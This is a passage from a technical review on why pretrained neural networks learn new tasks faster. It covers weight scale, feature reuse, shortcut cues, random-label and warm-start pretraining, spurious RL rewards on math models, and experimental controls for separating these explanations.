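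Final test accuracy followed a different pattern, falling for both networks as the blocks shrank. The pretrained network's relative advantage also fell on photographs and clip art, as one would expect if it had been reusing features that shuffling destroyed. The advantage did not fall on quick drawings, which look least like ImageNet. The experiment therefore supports opposite conclusions about the importance of features, depending on whether one measures speed or final accuracy.

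The speed result has two limitations. First, it applies only to training images, and a network can fit scrambled training images quickly without learning anything that works on new ones. Second, the pretrained networks kept both their low-level statistics and the scale of their weights, so either could explain the speed. Raghu and colleagues' results make scale a plausible explanation.

Neyshabur and colleagues also found that the weights of pretrained networks stay close to their starting values during fine-tuning. On ordinary photographs, the weights of two separately fine-tuned networks were 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from random weights. Networks with weights partway between the two fine-tuned ones also performed well, while performance dropped partway between the two trained from random weights. Pretraining seems to put a network in a region of good solutions,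 so fine-tuning only has to change the weights a little. This helps explain fast learning on ordinary images, but it doesn't show whether the region is good because of object detectors, simple image statistics or something else.

### Labels drawn at random

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) first trained a network on labels that had no relationship to the images. They randomly labelled 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so VGG16, an older image-recognition network, could reduce its errors only by memorising the labels. They then trained it on 25,000 different images, with either the real labels or new random ones. In both cases, it learned faster than a network with no earlier training.

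Training tends to enlarge the weights, which might have explained the speed-up. Maennel and colleagues tested this by shrinking the weights after pretraining until each network had the same overall weight size as before pretraining. The speed-up remained in both VGG16 and ResNet-18. *Transfusion* used the opposite control, keeping the scale of the weights but destroying their structure.

What remained was a statistical match between the weights and the images. Consider two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Their covariance matrix is

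| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pixel 1** | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Pixel 2** | 0.9 | 1 |

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. One eigenvector of their covariance matrix is the sum of the pixels, which measures brightness and has an eigenvalue of 1.9. The other is their difference, which measures an edge and has an eigenvalue of 0.1. Random starting weights are equally spread in all directions. Maennel and colleagues prove that, if the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, training on random labels gives the first layer's weights a covariance matrix with the same eigenvectors as the data. The spread of the weights then differs between eigenvectors. In experiments, it was usually largest along those with medium eigenvalues.

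To test whether this match explains the speed, they drew new random weights for the first layer with the covariance that pretraining had produced. A small network learned as fast with these weights as with the pretrained ones, within measurement error. They then replaced pretraining with a procedure that uses images but no labels or training. For each layer in turn, they calculated the eigenvectors of its inputs, built its weights from them, and passed the images through to the next layer. The table shows test accuracy with real labels.

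| Layers constructed this way | After 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| First three | 40% | 56% |

With all three layers constructed, the network performed as well as one whose first three layers came from training on random labels. The benefit shrank from nine points after 100 updates to three after 1,000.

It is debatable whether such weights contain features. An individual filter from this kind of training can look like noise, and only the statistics of many filters match the images. Still, those statistics reflect real properties of photographs. Redrawing the weights independently with the same mean and variance, as Raghu and colleagues did, destroys the match. A researcher who uses only that control might therefore attribute the remaining advantage to object detectors when it comes from simple correlations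 between pixels.

Pretraining on random labels can also slow later learning. With a different initial scale and a different number of random categories, the same VGG16 network learned the second set of images more slowly than its scratch baseline. Many neurons in its later layers had stopped responding to most images. A ReLU neuron passes back no gradient when it outputs zero, so it cannot easily recover, and the network has less capacity for the new task. Widening the layer before the output from 64 to 1,024 neurons reduced the problem in a smaller network. Maennel and colleagues report that pretraining on random labels very often speeds up later training and rarely slows it, at least when both networks use the same hyperparameters.

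In the main example with real labels, networks pretrained on random labels reached a lower final test accuracy than their baselines, whether they had learned faster or slower.

### Fast training with worse results

A similar problem can occur when the earlier training used correct labels from the same task. Suppose a company collects more photographs every week. It can train a new network from scratch each time, or try to save time by continuing from last week's weights, which is called a warm start. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found that warm-started networks tend to do worse on new images than networks trained from scratch on the same full collection. They note that people therefore usually retrain from scratch.

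Warm-starting is a very favourable case for feature reuse, because the categories are the same and the later collection typically includes the earlier images. The first stage clearly teaches the network something about the task, and no shortcut cue is needed to explain the speed. However, a network that learns the training images faster can still end up worse.

Ash and Adams's remedy is to shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little random noise before continuing:

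new weights = λ × old weights + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

Shrinking the weights keeps their relative sizes, which preserves some of what the network has learned, and makes the network easier to change. It isn't fully clear why this works. Ash and Adams found that warm-started networks generalised better when their final weights were less similar to their starting weights, but their remedy leaves the weights closer to the original random values than an ordinary warm start does.

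*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) tested several remedies. Data augmentation brought warm-started networks close to networks trained from scratch without it, but networks trained from scratch with augmentation still did better. Shrinking and perturbing the weights helped on every dataset, and combining this with augmentation and a penalty on large weights narrowed the gap further. The study also found that modern networks can generally still fit the training data after a warm start but generalise less well, so a learning curve that plots only training accuracy would miss the damage.

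### When scale is not enough

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from language models against the impression, which the experiments of 2019 and 2020 could give, that pretrained networks learn fast mostly because their weights are well behaved. Before training on ordinary text, the models train briefly on sequences that a simple program generates. One exercise is to copy a list of symbols without the duplicates, and another is to continue a string of brackets so that every opening bracket is closed. The data contain no words or facts, so the model cannot memorise answers that it will need later.

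Small amounts of procedural data greatly reduced the ordinary data needed. After 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed only 55% of the web text to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached with all 655 million tokens. The figure was 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics problems, the latter after 10.4 million procedural tokens. These are times to threshold, measured in tokens, where the threshold is the final loss of the model trained from scratch. In a larger model with 1.3 billion weights, 82 million procedural tokens reduced the required web text to 66% and the required code to 75%.

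Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues looked for simple explanations using very small models and five kinds of test task. In one task, the model gets 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was about 11% without procedural pretraining and 98% after pretraining on brackets. They then ran four controls on the best pretrained models.

| Control | What it preserves | Result |
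|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the symbols within each pretraining sequence | How often each symbol occurs | Accuracy falls to the level of no pretraining |
| Shuffle the pretrained weights within each layer | The size and distribution of the weights | The benefit disappears, except for part of it on sorting |
| Add increasing noise to the pretrained weights | Approximate weight values | The benefit gradually declines |
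| Train from scratch with a penalty on diffuse attention | Focus on a few symbols at a time | Accuracy stays well below that of pretrained models |

The last control concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets it use earlier symbols. The pretrained models' attention had become concentrated on a few symbols, but forcing another model to concentrate its attention did not teach it which symbols to attend to.

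In *Transfusion*, shuffled weights kept a good part of the speed, but the second row shows that this does not hold for every task. The difference between the tasks may explain why. A network trained from scratch can learn to grade eye photographs, and well-scaled weights help it learn sooner. The small language model almost never learned to recall the right symbol within its training budget, because it lacked a mechanism that scaling could not provide.

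These controls are weaker evidence about the savings on ordinary text, because Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues ran them only on the small models. They also compared accuracy after a fixed amount of training, not speed. On ordinary text, evidence for useful structure comes from transferring only some of the layers. Copying the layers that process each symbol separately while giving the attention layers random weights reduced the web text needed from 55% to 42%. For pure code, copying only the attention layers worked best.

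Partial copying also shows that a comparison of whole networks can easily miss reusable features. After pretraining on removing duplicates, the small model scored 19% on the recall task when all its layers were copied, not much better than the 11% without pretraining. It scored 89% when only the attention layers were copied, because the other layers had learned something that interfered with the task.

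### How much fine-tuning keeps

Even when features do transfer, fine-tuning may discard most of what a network learned before. Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, tried to measure this by breaking a network's answer down into contributions from combinations of inputs. Their example is the phrase "green thumb", which suggests a good gardener although neither word does so alone. If *v* is the network's confidence in the right label when it sees only certain words, the contribution of the combination is

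*I* = *v*(green, thumb) − *v*(green) − *v*(thumb) + *v*(neither)

If the four values are 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the combination contributes 1.2. If it contributes only 0.4 after fine-tuning, the network has preserved 0.4 and discarded 0.8. If the contribution changes sign, the network has preserved none of it. For images, the inputs are patches instead of words.

Jiang, Cheng and Li applied this to two language models and four image networks pretrained on ImageNet. To measure the pretrained networks' knowledge of the new task, they froze the weights and trained only a new output layer. The fine-tuned networks preserved less than a third of this knowledge. They were more likely to lose combinations of many patches than combinations of a few.

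Networks trained from scratch on the new task learned only 13% to 45% of what the pretrained networks preserved. Jiang, Cheng and Li argue that this partly explains why pretrained networks reach higher final accuracy, since they learned things from the large pretraining dataset that they could not have learned from the small new one.

To measure speed, Jiang, Cheng and Li compared the combinations a network used after each epoch with those it used at the end of training. Fine-tuned networks approached their final state quickly and steadily. Networks trained from scratch approached theirs slowly and unevenly at first, then caught up. The researchers conclude that pretraining lets a network directly learn what the task requires, without first learning things it will later discard.

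This describes faster learning more than it explains it. A network with well-scaled weights might also settle into its final state sooner, and the study had no baseline with random weights of the same scale. Preserved knowledge also doesn't have to be about core features. If the background helps predict the label in both tasks, fine-tuning may preserve what the network learned about the background as well.

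### When a network reuses or refines its features

Weight scale can determine whether a network reuses its features at all, so scale and feature reuse are not entirely separate explanations. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows this in diagonal linear networks, which are simple models that multiply each input feature by a coefficient and add up the results. Each coefficient is the difference between two products, each of a first-layer weight and an output weight, so it can be positive or negative.

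When there are fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues derive which set gradient descent selects. It is the one with the lowest total cost, where a coefficient of size *z* costs

*q*(*z*) = (*m*/4) × (1 − √(1 + *u*²) + *u* arcsinh *u*), with *u* = 2*z*/*m*

and *m* depends on the feature's history:

*m* = 2*c*(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (*b*/*c*)²)) + γ²

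Here *b* is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, and *c* is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. λ compares the weights in the two layers before pretraining, and ranges from −1 if all the weight is in the output layer to 1 if it is all in the first layer. γ is the size to which the experimenter resets the output weights before fine-tuning. A larger *m* makes a feature easier to use.

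The table shows the formula's results for a coefficient of 1 and γ = 0. One feature had a coefficient of 3.16 in pretraining, and the other had none.

| Initial weights | Cost of the old feature | Cost of the new feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and balanced (*c* = 0.001, λ = 0) | 0.08 | 2.95 | Strong preference for old features |
| Large and balanced (*c* = 10, λ = 0) | 0.0122 | 0.0125 | Pretraining hardly matters |
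| Small, nearly all in the output layer (*c* = 0.001, λ = −0.999) | 2.7 | 6.4 | Weak preference for old features, strong preference for using few features |

In the first row, the penalty on a new feature is about 38 times that on an old one, so the network reuses what it learned before. But the penalty on an old feature grows almost with the square of its coefficient, so the network tends to spread its answer over many old features instead of picking out the few that the new task needs. In the third row, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient, which favours picking out a few features, but the penalty on a new feature is only about 2.4 times that on an old one. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of initial weights gives both the tendency to reuse old features and the tendency to pick out only a few at full strength.

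Intermediate settings give some of each. They work best when the new task needs only a subset of the old features, because the network can reuse old features and refine which ones it uses. A stronger preference for old features is better if the new task needs all of them, but harmful if it needs entirely different ones.

The theory describes the network at the end of fine-tuning, so it can predict how many examples the network needs but not how many updates. It also relies partly on a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, although simulations agreed with the theory's predictions. To test it on a realistic network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 narrow categories in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, for 50 randomly chosen pairs. Shrinking the early layers' initial weights improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, as the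 theory predicted, and enlarging all the initial weights reduced it. The individual settings did not always rank in the predicted order, but those differences were not statistically significant.

Two networks pretrained on the same data can therefore benefit from it by different amounts because their weights started at different scales. If one shows no advantage on a new task, pretraining may still have given it relevant features that fine-tuning did not use.

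### Early gains in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can quickly raise a language model's score on mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Training from scratch gives no useful baseline here, because a model with random weights would practically never produce a right answer to reward. Researchers therefore need other ways to tell new learning from what the model could already do.

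Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both correct and worthless rewards, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, rewarding agreement with wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the expected format by 13.8.

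Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them. They often failed to improve models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues argue that training made the Qwen model use an existing skill more often. Before training, it wrote computer code in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were more accurate than the rest. After training, the share was above 90%, even with worthless rewards.

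Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of updates. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never meets the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Without clipping, random rewards would raise and lower probabilities equally on average. Clipping blocks more of the increases for unlikely tokens, so training shifts the model towards what it already tends to do. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

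Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to a different cause, the model's exposure to the test problems in pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after the Qwen model's release, the Qwen model's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

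They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, while random and wrong rewards did not. This supports memorisation as an explanation for the earlier gains, but it doesn't exclude Shao and colleagues' account, because writing solutions as code may help less with long calculations like these than with competition problems.

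Some early gains may be smaller than they look. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with other measurements of the same models, and found that the papers' scores were often lower. If a model can solve a problem but gives its answer in a form that the test does not accept, a few updates can raise its score without improving its mathematics.

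All these results come from 2024 models, and the mix of causes may differ in newer ones. Testing on problems written after a model's release rules out memorised answers, but the model could still improve quickly by more often using a method it learned in pretraining.

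## Does earlier training make a network more likely to use the shortcut?

Earlier training can make a shortcut cue easier or harder for a network to use, depending on whether the cue predicted the labels in the earlier data, appeared without predicting them, or was absent.

The two-feature model from the discussion of early learning shows the difference most simply, because each update changes the cue's weight in proportion to the error times the cue's value, *x*_s.

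| Cue in the earlier task | Cue's weight when the new task begins |
|---|---|
| Predicted the labels | Large |
| Appeared at random | Close to zero |
| Did not appear | At its initial value, because *x*_s was always zero |

The same reasoning applies to the core feature, so earlier training can also protect a network by giving the core feature a head start.

Because a deep network has no single weight for a cue, researchers measure how easily they can read the cue from the network's representation, the set of internal values that the output layer receives. They freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from those values. If the probe succeeds, a new output layer could also learn to use the cue, but the network may not already use it.

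### Cues that predicted the earlier labels

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a cue to the earlier training: a yellow square on some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog categories. They left the labels unchanged. They trained ResNet-18 on these pictures and then adapted it to 11 other image collections, which had no yellow squares and between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each.

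They measured the cue's influence by adding the square to test images:

attack success rate = P(wrong answer with the square | right answer without it)

If a network classifies 800 images correctly and adding the square makes it misclassify 200 of them, the rate is 25%. A square can also cause mistakes by covering part of an object, so the researchers compared each network with one pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

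When the pretrained layers were frozen and only a new output layer was trained, the networks that had seen squares in pretraining were consistently more sensitive to them. Fine-tuning all the layers weakened the effect but did not remove it. But on CIFAR-10, every other architecture tested was less sensitive to the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning, so the ResNet-18 result may not be typical.

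Using more squares in pretraining made the original network more sensitive to them, but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned networks. The bias transferred even when only a small share of the pictures was marked.

Salman and colleagues explain the persistence with a linear model. If the cue's weight is 3 after pretraining and no new image contains the cue, each update to that weight is the error times zero, so the weight stays at 3 however long fine-tuning lasts. Adding squares at random to the new training images lets fine-tuning shrink the weight. This removed the bias when all layers could change, but did not fully remove it when only the output layer could.

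They found similar effects with less artificial cues. In one experiment, a network learned to tell old faces from young ones using the faces of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. It still associated men with old age after fine-tuning on equal numbers of all four groups. In another experiment, they pasted a chain-link pattern onto CIFAR-10 images. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, which has a category for chain-link fences, shifted their answers towards particular categories, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

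Earlier training had therefore introduced a shortcut that the baseline trained from scratch lacked. But the fence pattern and the squares did not predict labels in the new tasks, so they could not have helped the networks learn those tasks faster. They would affect learning speed on a new task only if they also predicted its labels.

### Cues that appeared without predicting the labels

A network can retain some information about a feature that was useless for its training task. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, placed pictures of two digits side by side and trained a network to name the left one. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer to name the right one. When the two digits were unrelated, a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) had made almost no use of the right half, according to a method that estimates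 each pixel's influence on the answer. The new output layer still did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Some information from the right half can get through even when the weights from that half start at zero. Mohamud and Brink tested this in a simpler, fully connected network. The new output layer still reached about 49% on pairs of handwritten digits and 19% on pairs of house numbers, similar to its results with random initial weights, because small changes to the weights during training had let some information through. Accuracy on the right digit rose as they made the two digits more closely related, which is consistent with the two-feature model.

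Findings on text fit this pattern less well. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) cites a 2021 result by Mendelson and Belinkov that a spurious feature was easier to extract from models trained on balanced data. The type of cue may be one reason. The right-hand digit was irrelevant to naming the left one, but the number of words two sentences share is useful for comparing them, even though it may mislead about whether one implies the other. In the 2022 study's own experiment with artificial sequences, a cue that was relevant in this way remained easy to extract whether its correlation with the label was weak or strong.

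### Cues that are new to the network

Gu and Shi's magenta square was new to their networks, and earlier training did not raise the networks' reliance on it.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compares pretrained networks with baselines trained from scratch on a larger scale. For CIFAR-10, they blended a small handwritten digit into the top-left corner of each image as the cue. In the clean version of the data, the digit was random. In the skewed version, they replaced 127 of every 128 images with ones in which the digit matched the category. The cue was the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour. The table shows ResNet-18's errors on clean test images, where the cue doesn't help.

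| Task | ImageNet weights, clean training | ImageNet weights, skewed training | Random weights, clean training | Random weights, skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a strong digit | 4.3% | 25.3% | 7.0% | 48.4% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 7.1% | 36.7% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 21.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the shortcut raised the error of the pretrained network by 21 points and that of the network trained from scratch by 41. The difference was much smaller on CelebA. It was also smaller for VGG-11, another image network, and on CelebA the shortcut hurt the pretrained VGG-11 slightly more than the VGG-11 trained from scratch.

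ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so pretraining probably made the core features of CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds easier to detect. It would help less with hair colour. Lim and colleagues' result with cats and dogs fits this explanation, since ImageNet pretraining made the true label more available than colour. But Tsoy and Konstantinov did not test the explanation, and they used separate hyperparameters for pretrained networks and those trained from scratch. Land and water also appear in ImageNet photographs, so the Waterbirds cue was not entirely new.

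### Reading a new cue from frozen features

A more demanding test of clean pretraining is whether its features still protect a network when the new cue is very reliable. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied the cue's reliability directly. They assigned a texture to each of CIFAR-10's ten categories and laid one of these textures over every image. With match probability *p*, the texture is the one assigned to the image's true category; otherwise, it comes from one of the other categories at random.

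With *K* categories, the information that the texture gives about the label, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1))

For ten categories, this is zero when the texture is random (*p* = 0.10) and 3.32 when the texture identifies the category (*p* = 1).

The researchers trained probes on six frozen, pretrained image networks and on raw pixels. They tested the probes on matched images, where texture and category were linked as in training, and on conflict images, where the texture belonged to the wrong category. Texture choice is the share of conflict images that the probe assigned to the texture's category.

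| *p* in probe training | Information in the texture | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 bits | 0.579 | 0.569 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 bits | 0.720 | 0.552 | 0.099 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 bits | 0.840 | 0.508 | 0.183 |
| 0.75 | 1.72 bits | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 3.32 bits | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.855 |

Conflict accuracy fell by 0.12 between *p* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.75, and by another 0.34 between *p* = 0.75 and *p* = 1. At *p* = 0.75, the texture still conflicted with the object in a quarter of the training images, so using the object helped the probe classify them correctly, but at *p* = 1 there were no such images. Matched accuracy rose throughout.

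When Park and colleagues also removed the texture from the test images, accuracy was 0.659 for probes trained at *p* = 0.10 and 0.356 for those trained at *p* = 1. When they blurred the object and left mostly texture, the probes trained at *p* = 0.10 predicted the texture's category 10.7% of the time, and those trained at *p* = 1 did so 83.7% of the time.

The ordering was the same at all four texture strengths tested, which suggests that the results don't simply reflect how strong the textures were. With the faintest textures, conflict accuracy fell from 0.704 at *p* = 0.10 to 0.282 at *p* = 1, and with the strongest it fell from 0.520 to 0.078.

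Degrading the training images did not help as long as the texture still predicted the label. With clear images at *p* = 0.50, one pretrained network had a matched accuracy of 0.894 and a conflict accuracy of 0.725. With degraded images at *p* = 1, its matched accuracy was 0.891, but its conflict accuracy was 0.037.

The frozen networks had never trained on these overlays, but a new output layer still learned to rely on the texture information in their representations.

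In *Continual Feature Selection*, Lesort (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into two classes, mostly vehicles and mostly animals, and added a coloured square of 2 × 2 pixels at a random position in each image. A network trained from scratch on these images was almost perfect with the squares and close to chance without them. Encoding the images with a model pretrained on CIFAR-100 nearly eliminated the problem. The size of the cue could explain why this worked for Lesort and not for Park and colleagues. Four pixels may have little effect on features that respond to whole objects, whereas a texture that covers the image changes many of those features.

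### Which layers learn the shortcut?

Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained versions in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. The blocks trained at the same time so that each could adapt to its neighbours.

They calculated two quantities from the error on clean test images. Spurious feature encoding is the error that disappears when a set of blocks learns from clean data and the rest from skewed data:

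encoding = error of the fully skewed network − error with these blocks clean

Core feature forgetting is the error that appears when the set of blocks learns from skewed data and the rest from clean data:

forgetting = error with these blocks skewed − error of the fully clean network

The table shows these as shares of the total damage for the pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with strong digits. Starting from the input, each column adds one more block and shows how much the share grows.

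| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Forgetting | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |

No single block produced the whole shortcut in any of the networks. Earlier blocks mainly encoded the cue, and later ones mainly lost the core feature. Exactly where this happened depended on the task and the architecture. For example, networks encoded the digit in earlier blocks than they encoded gender on CelebA.

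The forgetting row also shows that the representation learned from skewed data still contained most of the information about the object, although the fully skewed network did not use it. When only the output layer learned from clean data and all the earlier blocks learned from skewed data, just 24% of the damage remained.

In the opposite arrangement, the output layer learned from skewed data on top of clean blocks, and almost all the damage disappeared. Two differences could explain why this seems to contradict Park and colleagues, whose output layers learned the texture from frozen features. First, Tsoy and Konstantinov's clean blocks had trained on images with random digits, which favoured discarding the digit, whereas the networks that Park and colleagues froze had never trained on the overlays. Second, the clean blocks had already learned to recognise the categories in the test, so the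 cue could do little to improve the output layer's predictions. A useful follow-up would be to freeze a network trained on randomly assigned textures and then fit the same probes.

### How long does protection last?

Park and colleagues tested what happens when all the weights can change. They trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with textures at various match probabilities, then fine-tuned both on data in which texture was a strong shortcut. The table shows averages over the two networks and three seeds, with conflict accuracy first and texture choice second.

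| *p* in early training | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.305, 0.068 | 0.047, 0.827 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.243, 0.290 | 0.017, 0.941 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.154, 0.558 | 0.006, 0.981 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.088, 0.747 | 0.002, 0.994 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.000, 1.000 |

Early training with random textures delayed the networks' reliance on texture but did not prevent it. The networks relied less on texture at first. One epoch of fine-tuning removed most of that advantage, and none remained after 48 epochs.

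Protection lasted longer on an easier task. Park and colleagues also trained two small networks on handwritten digits drawn in textures, then fine-tuned them for one epoch on biased textures. The convolutional network had a conflict accuracy of 0.633 after early training with *p* = 0.25, and 0.032 after early training with *p* = 1. The attention-based network had 0.954 and 0.480. Digit shapes are simpler than the objects in photographs, so early training may have left a stronger core feature and less error that using the texture could reduce.

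This matters for the CIFAR-10 result because conflict accuracy before fine-tuning was only 0.305. The networks had not learned the objects well, and better ones might have kept their protection for longer. The textures were also artificial, and both networks were small by current standards. Park and colleagues did not include a network that started the shortcut-rich stage from random weights, so their comparison cannot show whether early training with random textures slowed adoption of the shortcut relative to no earlier training.

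Still, the result is a good reason not to treat clean pretraining as lasting protection. It is also compatible with Salman and colleagues' apparently opposite finding that an old cue can survive fine-tuning, because both results depend on which cues the new data reward. Park and colleagues' new data strongly rewarded using texture, while nothing in Salman and colleagues' new data penalized continued use of the yellow square.

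### Language models

Language models begin fine-tuning with many features already available, and this seems to influence which ones they use. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a probe could extract each feature from a pretrained model. According to *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), the models tended to generalise from the features that were easier to extract.

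Code length, described earlier as a measure of learning speed, is one way to measure how easily a feature can be extracted. Suppose a probe needs 40 kilobits to transmit the labels for the cue and 120 for the core feature. The cue is then easier to extract, so we would expect the fine-tuned model to favour it if both fit the training data. If pretraining on other text reduced the core feature's code length to 30 kilobits, we would expect the model to favour the core feature instead.

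*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes Lovering and colleagues' prediction as depending on both extractability and the evidence in the fine-tuning data, such as examples where the cue and the core feature disagree. The paper found a similar bias towards more extractable features when models learned from rewards instead of labelled examples.

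Work on social stereotypes suggests that fine-tuning data can matter more than pretraining. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced the biases in language models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks. This did little to make the classifiers less discriminatory. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better than biases from pretraining did, though pretraining still had some influence.

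Changing the fine-tuning data can also reduce bias in image models. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that, for tasks such as recognising earrings or blond hair in CelebA, some versions of the fine-tuning data made the results fairer while keeping the performance gains from pretraining.

### Shortcuts across a sequence of tasks

Many continual learning methods deliberately preserve what a network learned earlier, including any shortcuts. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) measured this by making some CIFAR-100 categories mostly greyscale and others mostly colour, with a skew of up to 99%. They then switched test images between colour and greyscale and counted how often a right answer became wrong.

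Even with ordinary fine-tuning, a network relied more on colour in a balanced second task if its first task had been skewed than if that first task had been balanced. The effect was mostly larger for methods that protect old knowledge, and it grew as the experimenters strengthened the protection. It could persist through nine further balanced tasks. In a sequence of five tasks, the network relied more on colour in the last one when more of the earlier tasks had been skewed.

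Bias also transferred from the new task to the old one. When the new task was skewed and the old one balanced, this transfer was greater with methods that let the weights change more freely. A continual learning method can therefore reduce bias transfer in one direction and increase it in the other.

On CelebA, Lee and colleagues found that bias from the first task did not persist under ordinary fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues had found that it did, even when they fine-tuned all the layers on balanced faces. A weaker initial bias in Lee and colleagues' study cannot explain the difference, because their skew went up to 99%, compared with 80% in Salman and colleagues' experiment. The two studies divided the photographs into tasks and measured bias differently. They may also have differed in how much balanced training followed the skewed task, but neither group varied this amount to test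 its effect.

Lee and colleagues reduced the bias by storing a small set of images, with equal numbers from each group and category, and retraining only the output layers on them after the last task. For one method, this lowered the share of answers that changed with colour from 28.0% to 16.8% in sequences of ten tasks with varying skews, and raised accuracy from 59.6% to 66.9%. They warn that the representation may remain biased.

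Dividing data into tasks can also create shortcuts that would not exist if the network saw all the data together. Lesort calls these local spurious features. If one task contains only red cars and white bikes, the network can tell them apart by colour alone, but this fails when a later task adds white cars.

To isolate the problem from forgetting, he froze pretrained networks and trained a separate output layer for each of five tasks. The output layers were accurate when the options were limited to their own task's categories, but considerably less accurate when the options included the categories of all five tasks, even though no weights had changed. A simpler classifier that compared each image with the average of each category lost much less accuracy, so the larger number of options could not explain the whole drop. The pretrained features had nearly eliminated the effect of the coloured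 squares, but they did not solve this problem, because the output layers could still rely on features that worked only within one task.

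## Which experiments separate transfer from shortcut use?

When a pretrained network learns faster than its baseline trained from scratch, a researcher can change the test images, the training images or the starting weights and check whether the advantage remains. Each control can go wrong in a different way, and none rules out all the other explanations.

### Masking and conflict tests

A masking test compares a trained network's accuracy on the same images with and without the suspected cue. Differences in the photographs or categories can't explain a fall in accuracy, but the mask itself could, because it is also an unfamiliar input. Gu and Shi covered their magenta square with a black one. In training, every image from the two marked categories had magenta in that corner, so a black corner was new for those categories. The black square might confuse a network and lower its accuracy. It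 might also work as a weaker version of the cue, since it has the same size, position and sharp edges.

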